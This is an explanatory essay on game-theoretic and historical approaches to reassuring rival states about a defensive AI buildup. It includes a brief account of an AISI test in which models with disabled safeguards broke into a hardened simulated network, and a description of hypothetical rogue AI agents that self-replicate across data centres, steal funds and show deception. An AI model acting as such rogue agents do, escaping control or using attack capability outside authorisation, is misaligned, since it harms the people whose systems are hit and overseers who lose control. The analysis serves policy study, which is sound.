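# Reassuring rivals that a defensive AI buildup is defensive

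## Why a defensive AI system can look like a threat

A stabilization system is a set of AI capabilities built to detect and block catastrophic threats, such as rogue AI agents or large cyberattacks, across many countries or the whole world. It is still a proposal, although several of its parts exist. The state or coalition that builds one (the builder) may want only protection, but a state that fears the builder (a rival) cannot directly observe that intention. The rival can see the builder acquiring very capable AI, access to computers far beyond the builder's borders, and some means of shutting them down.

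Scholars of international relations long ago studied the same problem with warships, forts and missiles. Their work explains most of why a defensive AI buildup alarms rivals, but this section first describes what a defensive AI system would do.

### One set of tools, two uses

Much of a defensive AI's work would be finding and patching vulnerabilities, software flaws that let intruders in. The AI reads code and probes running systems to find a flaw, often confirms it by writing a program that exploits it, and then writes a patch. An attacker would do the same work up to the point of writing the patch. The builder then chooses whether to release the patch or keep the exploit, and outsiders cannot easily tell which it chose.

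Even a builder with honest defensive aims holds a usable weapon for a while. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes the "patch lag" of critical infrastructure. Operators leave software unrepaired for years, sometimes decades, because the plant cannot stop running, the developer has gone out of business or other equipment depends on the old version. A builder that scanned the world's software would therefore still have a list of exploitable flaws in its rival's infrastructure long after publishing the fixes.

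A test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the British government, gives an idea of how far a single model can reach. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The testers gave each model a machine with access to the network but no login credentials, and its only objective was to gain administrative control of the company's research systems. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. According to Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, the median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. A model had first completed an easier AISI network only that April, in 3 of 10 attempts.

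The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI notes in its technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), that it had disabled the models' cyber safeguards. Zorz adds that no human or AI team responded to the intrusion, some of Windows' built-in protections were off, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than the designers intended. A ministry or grid operator with a competent security team would be harder to break into. But the fact that the safeguards were disabled would do little to reassure a rival, because a builder decides what safeguards its own models have. The price would do little to reassure a rival either, because ten thousand attempts at $168 each would cost about $1.7 million, which a state could afford many times over.

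A second function is detecting rogue agents, meaning AI programs that act outside anyone's authorised control. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine one copying itself into scattered data centres and funding itself by theft, much as North Korea has stolen billions through hacking. Some warning signs have already appeared. During one of its own cyber tests, in which the testers had allowed internet access, AISI saw risks around autonomy and deception emerge in the real world more clearly than ever before, without specific prompting. To catch such agents across many countries, the builder would need sensors in foreign networks, records of who runs what on which machines, and the ability to stop a program quickly. An intelligence service would want the same capabilities, because they can also be used to read a rival's research or shut down an air-defence computer.

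Monitoring dangerous computing can also look like a threat. Training and running the strongest AI systems takes large numbers of specialised chips, so a defender wants to know where the chips are and how they are being used. Hendrycks and colleagues describe two chip features that could help. A chip can measure signal delays from several landmarks to determine its location to within tens to hundreds of kilometres. It can also require a new cryptographic signature at regular intervals and stop working without one. Both features are meant to counter smuggling. But in a conflict, the register of locations would also serve as a target list, and whoever held the signing keys could shut down a rival's AI industry by refusing to renew the signatures.

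### The security dilemma and Jervis's four cases

States face a security dilemma when the steps one takes for its own safety make others less safe, so that they respond in kind. In his classic analysis, *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis observes that a householder can put bars on the windows without alarming anyone but criminals. States can seldom protect themselves without alarming others. Britain needed a navy large enough to protect its shipping lanes, but any navy of that size could also raid coasts and isolate colonies. When Germany built a fleet before the First World War, the British saw it as a weapon aimed at them. Jervis judges that they were right but overlooked how much their own ships already threatened German trade and colonies.

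Good intentions do not solve the problem, because leaders can change their minds and cannot bind their successors. Jervis argues that the strongest driver of the security dilemma is how much a state would lose by trusting a rival that then exploits it. A state can wait to see what its rival does if it could survive being cheated, but it must act on the first ambiguous sign if a surprise could destroy it.

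Powerful AI may greatly raise the stakes for rivals, who may fear that it will give its holder a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that the holder could impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) argues that it is far from clear that AI could confer such an advantage, because the holder would have to reduce the expected harm from a retaliatory attack below disastrous levels. But the paper also points out that a rival need not be sure. If its officials come to believe that the danger is serious, they may act on that belief.

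Jervis argues that how severe the security dilemma is depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether an observer can tell an offensive posture from a defensive one. Together, these two variables give four cases.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Postures look alike** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states arm like aggressors, and striking first pays | A security dilemma, but states may still find compatible ways to be safe |
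| **Postures look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression remains possible; preparations give warning | Doubly stable |

Europe before 1914 came close to the doubly dangerous case. Its leaders thought that attack had a large advantage and saw little difference between preparing to attack and preparing to defend, so each crisis gave them a reason to mobilise first. Jervis thinks that if they had understood how strong defence had become, they would have been in the doubly stable case, and even Germany, with powerful enemies on two sides, could have made itself secure. A rival will likewise respond to what it believes about AI, whether or not the belief is correct.

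When offensive and defensive postures look different, peaceful states can recognise one another, get warning of an attack being prepared, and agree to ban weapons that are useful for attacking. But the two are hard to tell apart. Jervis considers immobility the clearest sign of defence, since a fort cannot occupy a neighbour's land, and he classes weapons that depend on surprise as almost always offensive. Even so, defences can help an aggressor in some contexts. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles to cover the battlefield. In 1936 the German foreign minister expected new fortifications in the west to change the foreign policies of central European countries, because France would no longer be able to march into Germany.

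Nuclear weapons reverse the usual labels of "offensive" and "defensive". When two states deter each other by threatening retaliation, a shield over one side's cities frees that side to strike, so Jervis classes city defences as predominantly offensive. A stabilization system could alarm rivals for the same reason. If it made its builder nearly immune to cyberattack while rivals stayed exposed, they would lose one way to retaliate, even if the system never touched their networks.

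### Where AI defence falls in the grid

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that AI often favours the attacker over the defender. An engineered pathogen can spread faster than anyone can develop a cure, and an intruder needs only one overlooked flaw, while the defender must find them all. They make an exception for software that is updated frequently, such as the Chrome browser. The AISI result is consistent with their view, but the network tested had no active defenders, so the result doesn't show which side would win a real contest.

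Telling the postures apart is harder still. The same model can repair one network and break into another without any change visible from outside. The system's products are easier to classify. An undisclosed flaw is useful only while the victim doesn't know about it, so a stockpile of such flaws counts as offensive under Jervis's remark about surprise. A published patch still works when everybody knows about it, as a fort does. But a builder can show its patches to the world far more easily than it can show that it has no stockpile of flaws.

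AI defence therefore starts out near the doubly dangerous corner of the grid. A state can move away from it by making defence stronger than attack, or by making the defensive parts visibly different, for instance by building systems that can only defend. The second option matters more than the grid suggests. *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* (Montgomery, 2006) argues that a defensive advantage can itself make reassurance difficult. It encourages all states to adopt defences, so rivals learn little when a particular state does so, and that state must then make large concessions to reveal benign motives. According to the paper, states can reveal their motives without endangering themselves only when offence and defence differ and neither has the advantage.

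### Drexler's proposal

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, wants to take both approaches at once. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he proposes rapidly deploying verifiably defensive systems, in a coordinated way and on a scale that would make attack pointless. He calls the result defensive stability. AI itself would provide the means, since Drexler treats it as a resource that expands "implementation capacity", the ability to design, produce, deploy and adapt complex systems from end to end.

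This argument depends mainly on scale. People who ask whether a technology favours offence or defence tend to assume that both sides field roughly equal amounts of it. Drexler calls that assumption misleading in *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*. With enough productive capacity, states could deploy enough defensive equipment to overwhelm existing weapons, and verification would stop anyone from deploying new ones. A technology that favours the attacker at equal numbers might then favour the defender.

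Drexler also offers a reason why rivals would agree. Suppose that AI could multiply the world's resources a thousandfold, and that each doubling of wealth is worth the same to a state (logarithmic utility). For a state that holds half of today's resources, keeping half of the larger total is worth ln(1000), or about 6.9 units. Seizing 90% instead of 50% adds only ln(1.8), or about 0.6, so it would be foolish to risk the first gain for the second. Drexler concedes that this calculation addresses greed but not fear. To address fear, he relies on "structured transparency", negotiated arrangements that reveal particular facts, such as the absence of a planned attack, while protecting other secrets.

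None of this requires a policy change now. Drexler expects the great powers to keep competing, and asks analysts to prepare plans for a late pivot, which governments could adopt when the risks of the race become too obvious to ignore. Changing military postures might then take years, or months if the timeline is compressed.

The proposal depends on much that nobody has yet shown. Superhuman AI must remain steerable, which Drexler hopes to achieve by splitting work into bounded tasks and having systems criticise and monitor one another. Production must expand enormously. Verification must work between states that distrust each other. Drexler accepts that checking supply chains might seem to require checking the inspection equipment too, but he argues that confidence can grow from an imperfect start. Most importantly, deployment must be coordinated. A single builder who acts first has the productive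 capacity without the agreement, and factories that can make defences in overwhelming numbers could make just as many weapons. In a note to *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, Drexler writes that if one power became confident of winning, an adversary might regard this as an existential threat that calls for a pre-emptive strike.

### What an unconvinced rival might do

A rival that doubts the buildup is defensive may race to catch up. In a race, both sides have reason to accept risks they would otherwise refuse. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials would tolerate a 10% or greater chance of losing control of their own AI if the alternative was falling behind. This would be an especially bad outcome for a builder trying to guard against rogue AI, because its defensive effort would have helped create the danger.

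The other course is preventive action, meaning sabotage or attack to stop the builder before it becomes too strong. This can range from espionage and tampering with a training run, to open cyberattacks on power and cooling, to missile strikes on data centres. In the early 1960s, for example, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme.

Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, base a theory of deterrence on this threat. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. They argue that a superintelligent AI (one vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) would endanger everyone if the leading state lost control of it, and would endanger that state's rivals even if it kept control. The rivals therefore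 have a motive to stop the project, and Hendrycks and colleagues think that they also have the means. Above-ground data centres cannot withstand hypersonic missiles. Burying them would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and the project would still be vulnerable to hackers and insiders. Any state that bids for dominance must therefore expect others to disable its project, which should deter it from trying.

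Promises do little to reassure rivals under mutual sabotage because, as Hendrycks and Khoja write in a 2025 article quoted by Patell and Guest, "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them". The stability of mutual sabotage depends on every state remaining vulnerable, but a stabilization system that is good at blocking cyberattacks would also protect its builder's own data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the superpowers limited missile defences by treaty in 1972 for a similar reason, and they recommend that states reach understandings not to fortify AI projects.

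Their theory still has a role for reassurance. A rival that cannot tell a bid for dominance from an ordinary commercial service might attack the wrong data centre, so they want inspections and other transparency measures to distinguish the two. If a rival can believe an inspector's report on what a data centre is doing, at least some assurances about AI have value. It is still hard for a state to reassure rivals about what it will do later with power it does not yet have.

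### How much trust is enough

Patell and Guest answer that reassurance can work without making a rival certain of the builder's goodwill. They write about the United States as the builder, and note that its adversaries may doubt whether a decisive strategic advantage is possible, whether the United States is on course to get one, and whether it would use one to threaten their survival. Preventive war also carries a risk of nuclear escalation. Reassurance succeeds if it keeps the rival from seeing attack as the better choice.

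Let *p* be the rival's estimate of the chance that the builder will gain such an advantage and use it to destroy the rival's independence. Let *L* be the rival's loss if that happens, and *C* its expected loss from launching a preventive attack. Assuming for simplicity that an attack would remove the danger, the rival has reason to attack when *p* × *L* exceeds *C*, or equivalently when *p* exceeds *C*/*L*. Suppose this threshold is 10%. A rival that assigns a 50% probability to each of the three doubts arrives at a *p* of 12.5% and has reason to attack. If the builder can lower the last estimate, about its intentions, to 20%, *p* falls to 5% and the rival no longer has reason to attack, even though it still distrusts the builder.

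The numbers are invented, but the same formula shows where the reply weakens. Once the rival is certain that the builder will gain the advantage, it will be reassured only if it puts the chance that the builder is hostile below 10%. Patell and Guest grant that their measures would probably not fully reassure a rival convinced that the advantage is coming and that the builder is hostile. A state that values its survival above everything else will also set its threshold very low. A rival that expects to catch up may be easier to reassure, since the assurances need to last only until it does. But a state's threshold for racing is surely well below its threshold for attacking, so a builder could avert a war and still end up in an arms race.

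A state can try to change such estimates through confidence-building measures, cheap talk or costly signals. A confidence-building measure is an arrangement, often voluntary, that reduces secrecy or improves communication between rivals without cutting their forces. Cheap talk is a statement that a deceiver can make as easily as an honest speaker, so it proves little. A costly signal is an action that is informative because it requires a sacrifice that a state with hostile aims would be less willing to make. A leader's promise to use a stabilization system only for defence is cheap talk unless the leader would lose something by breaking it.

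## What makes a reassurance believable

Rivals can judge any measure a builder offers by asking whether a builder that planned to dominate them would take it too and, if so, how much harm that builder could still do. A large sacrifice alone does not make a signal informative, because a state that expects to dominate the world can accept a large sacrifice to deceive its rivals.

A measure can reassure a rival in two ways. If aggressive builders would usually refuse it, accepting it is evidence that the builder is restrained. Signalling models use the word *type* for the hidden fact that others try to infer, which here is whether the builder is restrained or aggressive. If aggressive builders would accept the measure but could then do little damage, or would gain nothing by trying, the rival can hold back without knowing the builder's type. A measure that does neither is no more reassuring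 than a speech.

### A worked example

Suppose a rival loses 20 units if it attacks now (*C*), and 100 if it holds back and an aggressive builder later exploits it (*L*). Assume for now that an aggressive builder would certainly succeed. The rival will then attack if it puts the chance that the builder is aggressive above a threshold of *C*/*L*, or 20%. It initially puts that chance at 50%, so it will attack unless something changes.

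The builder now accepts a demanding measure, such as letting foreign inspectors into its data centres. Suppose that 90% of restrained builders would accept it, and 20% of aggressive ones. Among 100 builders of each type, 90 restrained and 20 aggressive ones would accept, so the rival's suspicion that this builder is aggressive falls from 50% to 20/110, or 18%. That is just low enough for the rival to hold back. If the builder had refused, the suspicion would have risen to 89%, because 80 of the 90 builders that refuse are aggressive.

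The result is fragile. If 30% of aggressive builders accepted instead of 20%, belief in restraint would reach only 75% and the rival would attack. The rival's belief depends on the ratio between the two types' acceptance rates, which was 90 to 20, or 4.5, in the original example. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, the rival multiplies its odds on restraint by that ratio. Starting from even odds, it needs a ratio of at least 4 to bring its suspicion down to 20%. A rival that starts out 80% suspicious needs a ratio of 16. If both types accept a measure equally often, the ratio is 1 and a rival that started at 50% stays there, however much the builder has spent.

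A limit on the system itself works differently, by reducing what the rival could lose. Suppose it cuts the rival's worst loss from 100 to 30, and both types accept it equally often. The rival learns nothing from the acceptance and still thinks aggression is 50% likely. But attacking is now its better option only if that probability is above 20/30, or 67%, so it holds back. Its suspicion could even grow somewhat without making attack the better option.

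### Four kinds of cost and the foreclosure guarantee

In 1997 the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways of making a signal costly. A state can sink costs, by incurring a cost now that it cannot recover whatever happens next, or it can tie its hands, by arranging to incur a cost later if it breaks its word. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, points out that these differ in when the state incurs the cost and whether the cost depends on what the state does later. That makes four possible combinations, and Quek named the other two installment costs and reducible costs.

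| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Does later conduct matter? | Example from threats | Example for a builder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes: it pays only if it breaks its word | A leader vows in public to defend an ally | A leader vows in public never to turn the system on another state |
| Sunk | Now | No | Building a nuclear base in an ally's country | Building a centre for foreign inspectors |
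| Installment | Later | No | Running the base every year | Running the centre every year |
| Reducible | Now | Yes: it recovers the cost by keeping its word | Building bomb shelters, which make a war less costly if it comes | Leaving a deposit that a third party returns if the builder shows restraint |

Most real signals combine several kinds of cost. An American nuclear base in Europe has a sunk cost for construction and an installment cost for upkeep, and the upkeep can easily be the larger of the two. Quek cites a total of $384 million for the special infrastructure at European air bases, and estimates upkeep at about $260 million a year for a single base. However, installments have a weakness as a signal, because a state may be able to stop paying them.

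Reducible costs may explain why rivals believe some gestures that seem to require little sacrifice. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, President Kennedy started a civil defence programme and planned fallout shelters. Neither would have helped American troops win, but both would have reduced the harm a war did to the United States, which made the threat to fight one more believable. A state building defensive AI needs to make its promise not to attack believable instead. Patell and Guest adapt the idea so that the state recovers its outlay by not attacking, for instance by placing assets in escrow and forfeiting them if it breaks its commitment.

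All four kinds of cost leave the builder free to attack, and at most make attacking less attractive. A foreclosure guarantee would prevent the builder from using the system to attack, even if it later wanted to. An AI system would provide such a guarantee if it lacked the necessary capabilities, or if it reliably refused to use them even on its operator's orders. Patell and Guest reason that a rival confident in the guarantee would be completely reassured. In the worked example, the guarantee would reduce the rival's worst loss to zero, so no level of suspicion would justify attacking the builder. But the rival must be able to confirm that the guarantee is real and that the builder has no other system without it.

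### A model in which the aggressor can wait

Patell and Guest study the four kinds of cost by adapting a game that Fearon used to study how a state can show it is willing to fight. They use it to study how a state can show it is willing not to fight. Their game has two players, a builder and a rival, and three stages.

1. Chance sets the builder's type. The builder knows it, while the rival knows only the odds. The builder then chooses the size of its signal, *m*, which may be zero.
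2. The rival sees the signal and decides whether to launch a preventive war. A war costs each side *C* and ends the game.
3. If there is no war, the builder gains a decisive strategic advantage and decides whether to exploit it. If it does, the rival loses *L*, which is larger than *C*. An aggressive builder gains *G* from exploiting the advantage, and a restrained builder gains nothing.

The signal enters the builder's payoffs in a different place for each kind of cost. The table shows the payoffs for an aggressive builder. A restrained builder's payoffs are the same, except that *G* is zero.

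| Kind of cost | The rival attacks | The builder exploits its advantage | The builder holds back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | −*C* − *m* | *G* − *m* | −*m* |
| Installment | −*C* | *G* − *m* | −*m* |
| Tying hands | −*C* | *G* − *m* | 0 |
| Reducible | −*C* − *m* | *G* − *m* | 0 |

Suppose *C* is 20 and *L* is 100, as before, and dominance is worth 200 to an aggressive builder. With a sunk cost, exploiting the advantage beats holding back by 200 whatever the builder has already paid, so the payment does not change what it will do at the last stage. The payment could still reveal the builder's type, but only if there were a price that restrained builders would pay and aggressive ones would not. A restrained builder pays only to avoid a war, so it will pay up to 20. An aggressive builder pays for both peace and the chance to dominate, so it will pay up to 220. Any price high enough to deter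 the aggressive builder would therefore also deter the restrained one. The same reasoning rules out installment costs.

Tying hands changes the last stage by adding a penalty for breaking the promise. If the penalty is 50, an aggressive builder still gains 150 overall by exploiting its advantage, so it makes the promise, waits and breaks it. Once the penalty reaches 200, the builder gains nothing by breaking the promise. The rival can work this out in advance, so it has no reason to attack. In general, the promise works only if the penalty, *m*, is at least as large as the gain from exploiting the advantage, *G*.

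Even then the rival doesn't learn which type it faces. Both types make the promise, which game theorists call *pooling*, because the alternative is war. The rival is reassured because an aggressive builder would now behave like a restrained one. In the model, the rival takes a missing promise as a sign that it will be exploited, and attacks. A rival that was not very suspicious to begin with might not attack.

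Patell and Guest find one exception, in which the types separate. An aggressive builder might consider leaving its advantage unused at least as bad as a war, perhaps because the rival could catch up. If the penalty is also at least *G* + *C* (220 in the example), that builder would rather fight at once than make a promise that binds it. The promise then identifies restrained builders, but only because aggressive ones choose to be attacked. Even with these preferences, sunk costs cannot separate the types.

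Reducible costs need a deposit at least as large as *G*, but because the penalty consists of real assets, they don't depend, as promises do, on voters or foreign governments being willing to punish the builder. The deposit must still be out of reach of a builder that has just become far stronger than everyone else. A partial solution is for the holder to destroy the deposit at the first sign of an attack. To keep the deposit, the builder would then have to strike the rival and the holder at the same moment.

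### The power-shift and type-shift problems

The condition that *m* be at least *G* is hard to meet because *G* may be enormous, and because the builder faces the penalty after it has become powerful. Patell and Guest call this the power-shift problem. A signal has to govern conduct in a future where the builder faces far fewer constraints than today. Other states usually punish a broken promise in their later dealings with the offender, but a state with a decisive strategic advantage might not care how they treat it. Its voters might not object to breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if they benefit.

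Material penalties for breaking a promise also shrink as the builder grows richer. If AI multiplied the builder's economy by ten, a deposit worth 10% of its annual income would soon be worth 1%. Patell and Guest think some reputational penalty would remain, since a state that could prosper peacefully would lose something by ruling as a tyrant, but that it would probably be too small to make a promise credible by itself.

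The type-shift problem, which Jervis raised, is that good intentions may not last. Most signalling models fix a state's type for the whole game, but approaching overwhelming power may itself tempt a previously restrained government to become aggressive. Even a rival that is sure the builder is restrained today will attack if it thinks the chance of a later turn to aggression is above *C*/*L*, which is 20% in the example. If the builder has a 5% chance of turning aggressive each year, the cumulative chance passes 20% in the fifth year. If the rival is only 82% sure of the builder's restraint to start with, a chance of about 2% that the builder later turns aggressive is enough to push the rival's suspicion back above 20%.

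Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, describe two cases in which reassurances failed after a change of leaders. Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, declined to annex Austrian territory after defeating Austria and bound Germany by a series of treaties. This calmed Germany's neighbours and delayed an alliance between France and Russia, until his successors abandoned his policy of restraint. In 2003 the Libyan leader Muammar al-Gadhafi obtained American assurances against regime change before dismantling his nuclear programme. Eight years later, under another president, the United States intervened militarily against his regime.

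These cases suggest that a builder should be wary of relying on measures that only reveal its intentions, because a later government may not share them. A large enough penalty would also restrain an aggressive successor, unless it valued dominance more than the penalty's designers had expected. A foreclosure guarantee would bind any government that could not reverse it.

### Kydd's model of trust

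Andrew Kydd, a political scientist, reached a much more hopeful conclusion in a 2005 model, which *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) describes and tests. He was responding to offensive realists, who hold that states must assume the worst about one another. They argue that useful signals hardly ever exist. When states feel insecure, a conciliatory step is too dangerous even for a peaceful state, and when they feel safe, it carries so little risk that an aggressor will take it too.

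Kydd's reply starts from a difference in what aggressive and restrained states give up when they cooperate. Both suffer equally if they cooperate and the other side takes advantage. But only an aggressive state gains by taking advantage of others, so when it cooperates it gives up an opportunity that a restrained state never wanted. The table shows the payoffs that Yoder and Haynes use to illustrate the model, where they call restrained states benign and aggressive states hostile.

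| What the state does | Other side cooperates | Other side competes |
|---|---|---|
| Restrained state cooperates | 2 | −1 |
| Restrained state competes | 1 | 0 |
| Aggressive state cooperates | 1 | −1 |
| Aggressive state competes | 2 | 0 |

The two states play two rounds, and the stakes in the first are *a* times those in the second, where *a* can be less or more than 1. Each state knows its own type but not the other's. Suppose each puts the chance that the other is restrained at one in three. If first-round behaviour reveals both types, two restrained states cooperate in the second round, and in any other pairing both compete.

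When the first-round stakes are *a* times those of the second round, an aggressive state that competes in the first round gains 2*a*/3 on average but reveals that it is aggressive. If it pretends to be restrained, it loses *a*/3 on average in the first round but can exploit a trusting partner in the second, for an average gain of 2/3. Pretending is therefore the worse choice once *a* is above 2/3. A restrained state that cooperates breaks even on average in the first round and can expect to gain 2/3 in the second. If it competes, it gains *a*/3 but ruins its chance of being trusted, so it will risk cooperating as long as *a* is below 2. When *a* is between 2/3 and 2, the two types behave differently and each side can tell which type it faces.

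Kydd proved that such a range exists "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". Lower trust calls for a smaller first step. With the same payoffs, if each side thinks there is a 10% chance that the other is restrained, the first round must be worth between 20% and 25% of the second. Diplomats would find that narrow range hard to hit because they cannot measure either number. If the first step succeeds, states can cooperate on something more important. Kydd applied his theory to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, whose troop cuts are a well-known attempt at this kind of reassurance.

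### Where the two models part

The models' answers differ mainly because of their assumptions about what an aggressor gives up by sending the signal. In Kydd's model, cooperating means passing up a chance to take advantage of the other side, and only an aggressive state minds losing that chance. In Patell and Guest's model, the builder spends resources it cannot recover or makes a promise, and can still win the whole prize afterward.

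In Kydd's model, if a decisive strategic advantage is worth a hundred times anything an aggressor could seize today, the first-round stakes are 1% of the second-round stakes. With the payoffs above, an aggressive state would then gain by pretending to be peaceful whenever trust was above 0.5%. The power-shift problem can thus be seen as an extreme case of a first step that is too small to reassure.

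A builder can reassure a rival more convincingly by giving up part of its means of attack, since an aggressive builder would lose some of the advantage it was waiting for and a restrained one would lose little. But in the game that Patell and Guest describe, even this would not show the rival which type of builder it faces. Refusing leads to war, so an aggressive builder would accept almost any limit to avoid it. That builder would keep whatever advantage the limit allowed, and the rival would benefit only from the reduction in that advantage.

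Both conclusions are weaker when rivals are unsure that dominance is possible. A 30% chance of dominance cuts the rival's expected loss from an aggressive builder to 30, as the limit did in the earlier example, so the rival can tolerate up to a 67% chance that the builder is aggressive.

Doubt about dominance can also make refusal informative. Suppose the rival puts the chance of dominance at 15%. Even if it were certain that the builder was aggressive, it would expect to lose 15 by waiting and 20 by attacking, so it would not attack a builder for refusing a limit. An aggressive builder could then refuse without being attacked and keep its options open, while a restrained one might accept for the sake of trade or a slower arms race. The rival would therefore again learn something about the builder if it accepted the limit.

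A smaller penalty can also be enough if the builder, too, is unsure whether a bid for dominance would work and must decide before finding out. If it has a 30% chance of winning 200, its expected gain is 60, so a penalty of 60 for trying is enough to deter it. Other states also keep some ability to punish the builder for breaking a promise, because it will still have to deal with them if its bid fails.

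A reassurance that works while dominance looks speculative may fail when dominance looks close. If progress in AI raised the rival's estimate of the chance of dominance from 30% to 60%, the suspicion it could tolerate would fall from 67% to 33%, even though the builder had done nothing new. The builder therefore has reason to accept limits early and to choose limits that would still bind later.

### Do people believe reassurances?

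Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's model in a laboratory at Purdue University with 321 subjects, almost all of them undergraduates. The experimenters repeatedly paired them at random and collected 8,046 observations. Each player's money payoffs determined whether they were a restrained or an aggressive type, and players knew whether the chance that their partner was restrained was one in three, one in two or two in three. First-round stakes ranged from 0.2 to 2 times those of the second round. Between rounds, players earned 50 cents for correctly guessing their partner's type.

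The signals worked in the direction Kydd predicted. Restrained players sent less than 60% of the cooperative signals at the lowest stakes and nearly 85% at the highest. Partners also trusted cooperative signals more when the stakes were higher. In the second round, pairs of restrained players cooperated most often if the first-round stakes had been intermediate.

However, players cooperated much less than the model implies. When they had a one-in-three chance of facing a restrained partner, 60% to 80% of restrained pairs failed to cooperate in the second round, even after intermediate first-round stakes. Kydd's claim that initial mistrust need not matter did not hold in the experiment. Students playing for a dollar are a poor stand-in for ministers, but they also didn't face the secrecy and garbled messages of real diplomacy, which make reassurance harder. A builder that faces a very mistrustful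 rival should expect even well-designed signals to fail often.

Quek compared the four kinds of cost in an online survey of 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Each respondent read that Country X had threatened Country Z with war over a piece of territory. They also read that the signal carried one of these costs, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant extremely costly. They then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The table gives the average ratings.

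| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

For three of the four kinds of cost, a small cost was no more convincing than none. Only reducible costs raised belief at both the small and high levels, possibly because respondents could see that X would get its money back by doing what it said. Installment costs had the weakest effect, and the difference between no cost and a high cost could have been due to chance.

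The respondents were judging threats, so the results may not apply to reassurance. A state that spends heavily to threaten a war shows that it cares about winning, but an aggressor may spend just as heavily to look peaceful. The high rating for large sunk costs therefore doesn't contradict Patell and Guest's model. The survey still gives a builder some reason to prefer deposits to token gestures.

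Cebul and colleagues studied reassurance directly in a March 2018 survey that asked a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans to act as policy advisers in a fictional crisis set in 2025. In the scenario, China demands that the United States recognise its claim to the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers and China calls the Diaoyu, and says it looks forward to peaceful relations. The survey randomly varied which country had military superiority in the region and whether China had kept to an earlier territorial deal with Vietnam or pressed Vietnam for more.

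Respondents then judged, on a five-point scale, whether China would challenge American forces even if the United States gave in. Chinese military superiority lowered belief in China's restraint by 0.18 points, and a record of keeping its word raised it by 0.34. The record helped about equally whether China was stronger or weaker, and it did not make China's threats less believable. It also made respondents about 13% less willing to resist the demand. These effects are modest, but they came from a single past episode. The finding about power is a problem for a builder, because the system it wants to reassure others about will make it stronger.

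A country that presses its neighbour for more is also behaving aggressively, so this design cannot isolate the effect of the broken promise. Takei (2025), in *International Reputation Costs and Assurances*, kept the behaviour the same. In May 2024 he surveyed 1,515 American adults about a future in which either China or Japan announces a massive military buildup. Half also read that the buildup could count as a breach of the country's earlier commitment to peace. He then asked everyone how likely they would be to believe that country's future commitments.

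On a four-point scale, the reminder lowered China's score by 0.40 points and that of Japan, an American ally, by only 0.16. The share of respondents who thought they would believe China fell by 18 percentage points. Rivals therefore judge a broken promise more harshly than friends do, so a promise to a rival ties a government's hands to some extent. But the reminder did not significantly reduce respondents' willingness to work with either government. Takei also notes that evidence that the public at home punishes leaders for broken promises is mixed. An earlier experiment found that Americans disapprove of a president who breaks a promise to stay out of a conflict, but he and a colleague could not replicate the result.

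A penalty of this size might restrain a state that expects to need its neighbours' trust again, but it is far smaller than the one Patell and Guest's model requires for a state about to gain a decisive strategic advantage. All three surveys also measured American public opinion, whereas an American builder would have to convince officials in Beijing or Moscow, who would be judging a danger to their own state's survival.

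## Steps the builder can take alone

Agreements on inspection or shared control can take years to negotiate, and a rival that fears the builder may refuse to talk at all. The builder can begin sooner by acting alone, for instance by cutting some of its forces or changing its own laws. But a state can usually reverse such steps without anyone's consent, so a rival has reason to discount them. Cold War governments tried such steps several times, and their experience gives some idea of what a builder of defensive AI could expect.

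### Osgood's arms race in reverse

In his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*, the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a strategy called graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction, or GRIT. He had noticed that each superpower responded quickly to the other's military moves, and hoped it would respond as quickly to conciliatory ones. In a talk that a Harvard student newspaper covered in *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961), he defined a unilateral initiative as an activity that is peaceful in itself and that the other side can copy. His examples included withdrawing from some foreign bases and making the American early-warning system work in both directions, to show that the United States did not intend to strike first.

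The magazine Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) quotes several of Osgood's rules. Together with his advice on keeping up one's strength, they amount to a procedure:

1. Announce the step publicly before taking it, present it as part of a deliberate policy of reducing tension, and invite the other side to respond in some form.
2. Carry it out, and keep going for a considerable time even if the other side does nothing or a crisis breaks out elsewhere.
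3. Take larger risks only as the other side reciprocates.
4. Vary the steps among military, scientific, economic and other fields, so that the opponent cannot predict the next one.
5. Keep enough strength to retaliate throughout.

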